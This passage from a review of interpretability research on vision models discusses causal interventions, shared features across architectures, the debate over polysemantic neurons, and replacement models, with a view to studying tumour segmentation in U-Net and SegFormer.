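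Schaumlöffel and colleagues paired photographs with copies in which software had removed one object and filled the gap. They kept only pairs where all three models recognised the object in the original and none detected it in the altered copy, which left 2,248 objects in 1,720 photographs. This excludes cases where a model predicts the object from its surroundings, such as a keyboard from a desk. It also means the findings apply to objects the models already recognise well.

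The first intervention replaced the image tokens covering the object with an average token. Localisation accuracy, averaged over three levels of strictness, fell from 35.3% to 5.9% in the smaller LLaVA model, from 47.0% to 7.4% in the larger one, and from 72.6% to 11.3% in InternVL. Replacing a similar number of random tokens lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues then shuffled the tokens within the object to see whether their arrangement matters. Accuracy hardly changed in the two LLaVA models, which share a design, and the researchers conclude that the tokens act as a container, marking the object's extent regardless of how its parts are arranged. But in InternVL accuracy fell from 72.6% to 37.7%, so the arrangement does matter in that model.

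To find the attention heads involved, they patched each head's output from the original photograph into the run on the altered copy. They did this for 50 photographs and calculated the fraction of the performance gap that each patch closed. The heads with large effects were mainly in layers 11 to 16 of the LLaVA models and layers 16 to 22 of InternVL. Classification and localisation depended on largely different heads, though the two tasks shared 15 to 20 of their 50 most important heads.

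They then ablated heads in the original setting, progressively setting the most important ones to zero. Localisation accuracy fell much more than when they removed equal numbers of heads with almost no patching effect. Removing the heads most important for classification also damaged localisation. They interpret this to mean that the model first identifies an object and then locates it. The same result would occur if both tasks needed some of the same earlier computations but neither depended on the other's result. If the model does identify objects before locating them, removing the localisation heads should also leave classification mostly intact, but they measured only localisation in this experiment.

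For experiments like this one, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) calls for matched controls on data not used to select the heads. By that standard, heads chosen because they had no effect are a weak control, and random heads from the same layers would be better.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues provide more causal evidence than Joseph or Stevens and colleagues do in their segmentation studies, because they used controlled image pairs, tested both restoration and removal, and measured the effects over many images. But a bounding box has only four coordinates. A model could place it correctly from the object's outermost points without deciding which pixels inside belong to the object, so the attention heads they found may not be the ones a segmentation model would use for its mask. Schaumlöffel and colleagues suggest studying segmentation in future work.

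### Segment Anything

Segment Anything outlines whatever object a user indicates, for example by clicking on it, without assigning a class. It would be an obvious model to study with causal interventions, but published studies that intervene on its internal activations seem to be rare, if there are any. In *Segment Anything* (2023), the paper that introduced the model, the developers averaged its image activations inside one mask and looked for other masks with similar averages. The closest matches were somewhat similar in shape and meaning, although the model was trained without class labels. These results, which the developers call preliminary, show that the activations contain information about the kind of object, but not whether the model uses it to draw the outline.

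To test whether the model needs to know what kind of object it is outlining, a researcher could keep the same click and image, suppress the activations that distinguish one kind of object from another, and measure whether the outline changes. If the outline stayed the same while a classifier could no longer identify the object from the activations, that would suggest the model can outline the object without information about its kind.

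### Turning the architecture contrast into a causal test

Testing whether SegFormer depends more on tumour latents than a U-Net does requires changing those latents in both trained networks on the same scans. Let C be a scan with a tumour and A the copy without it, prepared and checked as in the earlier case-study procedure. The researcher runs each network on C but sets its tumour latents to their values from A, adding only the resulting change to the original activations. The researcher then measures how much the tumour-minus-background score $D_R$ drops inside the expert's region.

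The scores of two networks can have different scales, so the researcher should divide the drop by the effect of replacing the whole layer in the same way:

$$q = \frac{D_R(C) - D_R(C \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{tumour latents from } A))}{D_R(C) - D_R(C \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{whole layer from } A))}$$

Invented results might look like this, with q or its equivalent in brackets:

| Activations replaced | Drop in the U-Net | Drop in SegFormer |
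|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Tumour latents | 0.6 (10%) | 2.4 (60%) |
| Background latents | 3.0 (50%) | 0.8 (20%) |
| Random latents | 0.3 (5%) | 0.2 (5%) |

These numbers would support Ahmed and colleagues' view that the U-Net segments tumours mainly through background latents. If replacing the tumour latents instead removed 60% of the effect in both networks, the difference between 2.8% and 28.8% would reflect only how active the latents are. The random latents should match the tumour latents in number and in how much replacing them changes the activations.

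If replacing the whole layer had little effect in the U-Net, q would be unstable, and the researcher would have to choose another layer or include the skip connections. The latents' labels should come from patients not used in the test. To attribute the difference to architecture, and not just to these two networks, the researcher would also have to repeat the experiment with several training runs, matched pretraining and more than one layer.

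## Shared features across architectures and their value for interpretability

Interventions on a U-Net and a SegFormer provide evidence about those two networks. If networks with different architectures tend to learn the same features, findings about one would help explain others, and researchers wouldn't have to start from scratch with each new model.

In *Zoom In*, an essay on InceptionV1, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They called this universality, and it was one of three claims that they labelled speculative. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle, and a circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. InceptionV1 is a convolutional image classifier that they had studied neuron by neuron, where a neuron is one channel. As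 evidence for universality, they pointed to neurons that detect curves in four convolutional networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet).

The claim combines several kinds of sharing, which need different tests:

| Claim | What both networks have | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Shared feature | A component that responds to curves at 45 degrees | Show both networks drawn curves at every angle |
| Shared circuit | The same earlier features feeding that component | Remove the earlier features and see whether the response to curves falls |
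| Shared use | The same effect of that component on the output | Remove the component and compare which outputs change |

Suppose one network detects a curve by combining short lines at slightly different angles and uses the result to recognise wheels. Another detects the curve by comparing the brightness on either side of it, but its later layers don't use the result. The two networks share a feature, but they compute it with different circuits and only the first uses it. Most of the evidence for universality is about shared features.

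### Curve detectors in two architectures

The curve neurons in InceptionV1 cover many angles but leave gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers and tested the latents on drawn curves of different angles and radii. Some latents closely matched the known neurons, while others responded to angles that no neuron covered. The autoencoder also split a neuron that responds to curves at two very different angles, mainly into two latents for single curves and one for both. A heavier penalty on the use of latents weakened the latent for both curves and strengthened the other two, which suggests that the latent for both was partly a failure of the autoencoder.

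This shows how comparing neurons could miss a shared feature. If one network has a neuron for curves at 30 degrees and another spreads the same information over several neurons, the second would seem to lack the feature. But Gorton describes the work as a very early report and gives selected examples. It covers one architecture, and because it changes only the images, it doesn't show what InceptionV1 does with the additional curve detectors.

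The transformer evidence comes from *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), who are not the Kim and colleagues who studied cue conflict. They trained autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers (CLIP, DINOv2 and one trained on class labels) and labelled 6,600 latents by hand, 200 per layer. In the second layer of the transformer trained on class labels, they found latents that each responded to curves at a particular angle and together covered every angle. Convolution and attention can therefore lead to much the same set of curve detectors. As in Gorton's study, the test with drawn curves measured what activates the latents, not how the model's output depends on them.

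Features with the same name can also behave differently. Kim and colleagues found a latent in the transformer's first layer that responds to L-shaped corners when they line up with the grid of patches, but not when they fall across several patches. A convolutional filter moves over the image in small steps, so it can respond in both cases. A researcher who tested the two networks only on aligned corners would conclude that they had the same corner detector, but shifting the image by a few pixels would reveal the difference.

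The transformers also had latents for positions, such as a particular row or column. Kim and colleagues attribute these latents to positional encodings, the numbers a transformer uses to represent where each patch lies, and compare the latents to similar units in language models.

### Matching components across several models

Testing one hand-picked feature at a time is slow, so other researchers have searched for matches automatically. In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid and colleagues (2023) compared eight vision models: three ResNet-50s with different training, two vision transformers, and three generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images. They gave the other models images produced by a GAN, resized each unit's activation map to a common grid, and correlated the maps across all images and positions. They counted two units as a match if each was among the other's closest counterparts.

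They also used the matches to edit pictures. They moved or enlarged the activation maps of matched units, then searched for a GAN input that would reproduce the change. The object in the resulting picture moved or grew accordingly. This is evidence that the GAN's units are tied to visible parts of its output, but it doesn't show that a ResNet-50 needs its matching units to classify an image.

Universal sparse autoencoders, introduced by Thasarathan and colleagues (2025), replace matching with a dictionary that several models share. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all the encoders write to the same list of latents. In each training step, the latents computed from one model's activations have to reconstruct the activations of every model:

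$$\mathcal{L}_i = \sum_j \big\| A_j - D_j\big(E_i(A_i)\big) \big\|$$

Here $A_i$ holds model $i$'s activations for a set of images, $E_i$ is model $i$'s encoder, and $D_j$ is model $j$'s decoder. Latent 212 then has the same role in reconstructing every model's activations, so its number is no longer arbitrary.

Thasarathan and colleagues applied the method to DINOv2, SigLIP and a transformer trained on labels. All three are vision transformers, so the shared latents are evidence that different kinds of training lead to similar features, not that different architectures do. The researchers also generated images that strongly activate the same latent in each model, but this changes the input and doesn't intervene directly on the internal activations. Because the objective rewards latents that are useful for all the models, researchers should repeat the analysis on untrained copies, as Heap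 and colleagues' results suggest.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even across images and text. They mainly measured similarity by finding each item's nearest neighbours in two networks and counting how many were the same. Larger and better language models had more neighbours in common with vision models.

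Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, object that some similarity scores rise simply because networks are wider or deeper. When they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in global measures disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. They therefore propose the weaker hypothesis that networks converge on local neighbourhoods.

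Neither version is about mechanisms, since even the tiny shape and colour networks would have identical neighbours.

### The neuron for cats and cars

One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and it has long served as an example of why neurons make poor units of analysis. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* presents it as a case of two unrelated features that happened to become attached to one neuron. A neuron with several unrelated roles is usually called polysemantic.

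*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Cammarata published in October 2026, rejects this reading. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks. According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, Cammarata looked again at a familiar grid of images and concluded that the neuron detects V-shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds pool tables, and reports that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell leave the neuron inactive.

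The flames and pool tables are the best evidence here because they are neither cats nor cars. But "pointed" is loose enough that it could fit many pictures after the fact. AISafety.info reports that the neuron also responds to cat legs, for example, which aren't obviously V-shaped. A stricter test would measure the neuron's response to drawn V-shapes with different angles and widths, as Gorton did with curves, and then use the results to predict its response to new photographs. To find out how the neuron affects the network's output, a researcher would also have to ablate it and measure the scores for cats, foxes and cars separately.

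Cammarata's broader claim is that InceptionV1 doesn't use superposition, a proposed explanation of polysemantic neurons in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so some neurons must have more than one role. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating the two as the same thing. In Geiger and colleagues' small network, each activation mixed both inputs even though there were two activations and only two inputs to represent. So even if Cammarata is right about InceptionV1, it doesn't follow that each of its neurons represents one thing.

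*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. The researchers thought this stored the car feature for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind. Cammarata's essay attributes most apparent mixtures of features to "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron acquires related roles as it learns. One neuron in a language model first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

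The essay attributes the messy neurons in InceptionV1's last layer to the network's design and to weak tools for studying it. Almost none of these neurons were interpretable in the original network, but Cammarata judges 99–100% of them easy to interpret in a modified architecture with the same size and training data. Across versions covering a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller networks had neurons for broad categories, such as cars, and larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car.

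### Nanda's objections and the numbers

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. Hindustan Times describes another concern, that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it.

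In language models, the share of neurons that count as interpretable depends heavily on the definition. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI generated short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The explanations accounted for more than half the variance of only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning. A neuron can have one main meaning even if a short explanation accounts for less than half of its variance, so the two percentages measure different things.

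Cammarata's estimate for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, is about 90%, with another 7% having two related roles and 2–4% not yet understood. These are percentages of neuron "poles", which appear to be a neuron's positive and negative activations counted separately. Cammarata calls this audit preliminary and acknowledges that the percentage depends on the thresholds for weak activations and for what counts as one thing. IBTimes UK described a companion paper meant to give the details as still to come, so outside researchers can't yet check most of the numbers.

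### Neurons as units of comparison

The dispute matters for comparing architectures because neurons have a practical advantage over latents. Neurons are already part of the network, so a researcher doesn't have to train an autoencoder on each model and then worry that the autoencoders failed in different ways. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives some independent support for using neurons. It reports that feed-forward neurons in language models are as sparse a set of features as the latents of sparse autoencoders, and it uses these neurons to trace circuits.

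Kim and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in vision transformers. People rated latents as more interpretable than neurons in every layer, and circuits made of latents accounted for the model's output much better. But their "neurons" appear to be individual numbers in the residual stream, the running sum between blocks. Every block reads from and writes to this sum through matrices, so there is no particular reason to expect a feature to line up with one number. There is more reason to expect a feature to line up with a feed-forward neuron, because each of those neurons passes through its own nonlinear function. So the two findings are compatible. The closest counterparts to feed-forward neurons are a U-Net's channels after ReLU and the numbers inside a SegFormer's feed-forward blocks after GELU.

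Cammarata's account also suggests that researchers should compare neurons by their responses to images rather than by their labels. Network dissection, which Heng and colleagues used, has no label for a V-shape shared by cats, cars and flames. If two networks both had a neuron for this shape, the method could label one "cat" and the other "car".

One-to-one matching has a further problem if larger networks divide categories more finely. Suppose 10% of images contain a car, and a small network has one neuron that is 1 for any car and 0 otherwise. A larger network has ten such neurons for ten equally common kinds of car. The correlation between the small network's neuron and any one of the ten is

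$$\frac{0.01 - 0.1 \times 0.01}{\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.01 \times 0.99}} \approx 0.30$$

Each of the ten neurons looks like a weak match for the small network's neuron when compared alone, but their sum reproduces it exactly. A fair comparison would allow groups of neurons to match a single one.

Nanda's objection about incomplete explanations is most serious for interventions, because ablating a neuron removes everything it does, including its minor roles. If the V-shape neurons in two networks have different minor roles, ablating them may damage different outputs even though both networks use V-shapes in the same way. To check for this, a researcher could change only the V-shapes in the image and compare the effect with that of ablation. A large difference would suggest that the neuron has other roles.

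### Replacing a transformer with latents

Even if features are widely shared, a method for finding them may depend on the architecture. The residual replacement model of Kim and colleagues represents a vision transformer as a graph. Each node is a latent in the residual stream, and each connection joins latents in neighbouring layers. To estimate the importance of a connection from latent u to latent d, they use a form of attribution patching:

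$$I(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \cdot \nabla_u d \cdot (u - u_0)$$

Here m is the score of the chosen class minus the average score of all classes, and $u_0$ is the median activation of u over the dataset. The formula multiplies the change in u by its estimated effect on d and by the estimated effect of d on the score. They start from the most important latents in the last layer and work backwards, keeping the latents with the strongest connections to those already chosen.

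To test a circuit, they replaced the latents outside it with their median values and measured how much of the class score remained. This table gives the percentage recovered, averaged over circuits of different sizes and 1,500 ImageNet images:

| Circuit | ViT trained on labels | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents, full method | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Latents, without gradient correction | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
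| Neurons, full method | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Random latents | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |

The gradient correction addresses the known problem of noisy gradients in vision transformers. It made a large difference in all three models, so a researcher who used attribution patching on a U-Net and a SegFormer without checking the estimates might find a clearer circuit in the U-Net only because its gradients were more reliable.

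They also removed each circuit from the full model to see whether the model needed it. By their measure, this lowered the score by at least 99.6%, but removing random latents lowered it by 78.1% to 90.1%, so the result is weaker evidence for the importance of the chosen latents than it first appears. In a more specific test, they removed latents from one layer and measured how much the circuit's later latents weakened. These weakened by an average of about 54% for the chosen circuits and 31–36% for random ones.

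The autoencoders and the formula would work in a convolutional network, since they require only activations and gradients. The graph is harder to transfer. In a vision transformer, everything that later layers receive passes through the residual stream, so connections between neighbouring layers are enough. In a U-Net, the graph would also need connections from the encoder to the decoder to represent the skip connections.

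Segmentation is also difficult to study, even in a transformer. Kim and colleagues average each latent over all the patches, which makes the circuits small enough to read and the calculation about 200 times faster. But averaging discards a tumour's location, so studying segmentation would require separate values for at least the tumour, its edge and the surrounding tissue.

### Replacing feed-forward blocks

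Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, replaced part of the network's computation directly. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of a feed-forward block from its input, instead of reconstructing the same activations. A cross-layer transcoder builds the prediction for layer j from latents in that layer and all earlier ones:

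$$\hat y_j = \sum_{i \le j} z_i\, W^{i \to j}_{dec}$$

Here $z_i$ holds the latents computed at layer i, and each matrix W converts them into a contribution to layer j's output. Because these contributions are summed, researchers can calculate how much of a layer's output comes from each earlier layer.

Chatzoudis and colleagues trained these transcoders on two versions of CLIP, with patches of 16 and 32 pixels. Averaged over the layers, the predictions accounted for 85% to 95% of the variance in the blocks' outputs. The middle layers were the hardest to predict. Classification accuracy held up when the transcoders replaced the blocks only in later layers or only for the CLS token. In one experiment, keeping only the four most important of twelve source layers recovered the original accuracy, while removing the most important layer substantially reduced accuracy.

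In some cases, accuracy improved after the replacement. This means the transcoder must be computing something different from the original network on at least some images, so it may not accurately explain how the original works.

Segmentation depends on the patches, so most of the success with CLS tokens is irrelevant to it. The transcoder processes each position separately, so it can't exactly reproduce SegFormer's feed-forward blocks, which include 3 × 3 convolutions. A version for SegFormer would need a convolution too. In a U-Net, a convolutional transcoder could imitate a pair of layers. But outside the skip connections, the plain U-Net has no running sum to which each layer adds its result, so we would lose the neat division into contributions from earlier layers.

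Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers as an open problem in mechanistic interpretability. These two methods suggest that transfer is also a problem between transformers, since SegFormer breaks assumptions that hold for CLIP.

### What a second architecture adds

Researchers often say they compare architectures to test whether a finding generalises. A second architecture is a harder test than a second training run, because the networks have less in common. For example, reliance on texture looked like a property of convolutional networks until researchers tried other designs and training methods. Curve detectors, however, appeared in both InceptionV1 and a vision transformer. Both networks learned from ImageNet photographs, so the curve detectors may reflect the kind of images used, and networks trained only on brain scans might have a different set.

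Comparisons can also help separate the effects of architecture from those of data if one of them stays fixed. Jiang and colleagues' normalisation experiment and Cammarata's redesign of InceptionV1 meet this condition. Most comparisons of released models vary both architecture and data, and adding more models rarely solves the problem.

The most dependable benefit of comparing architectures is that it exposes methods that work on only one of them. This doesn't require perfectly matched training, because if a transcoder can't represent SegFormer's feed-forward block, the cause is the block's design and not the training data. Other examples discussed earlier are dropping hidden patches from the input and freezing one layer at a time. A researcher who tried these methods on a single network might have mistaken their limits for facts about how networks work.

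There is a serious argument for studying one network carefully instead of comparing many. Adapting a method to six models leaves less time to check what a neuron does in any of them. Automated comparisons also tend to rely on quick labels, so a mistaken label can spread to every network in the study. If researchers had counted "cat and car" neurons in twenty architectures, they might have found many and become more confident in the wrong interpretation. Cammarata reached the new interpretation by looking again at one neuron, and argues that each part a researcher understands makes the next easier to explain.

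The history of InceptionV1 also supports the opposite view. Researchers studied that network in unusual detail for years and treated its messy last layer as evidence about neural networks in general. If Cammarata is right, much of the mess came from InceptionV1's design, which became clear only when researchers looked at a network with a different design. The comparison tested a hypothesis that came from close study, so it makes sense to do the close study first. For segmentation, this would mean tracing how one U-Net finds the edge of a tumour, then testing whether a SegFormer trained on the same scans uses the same steps.
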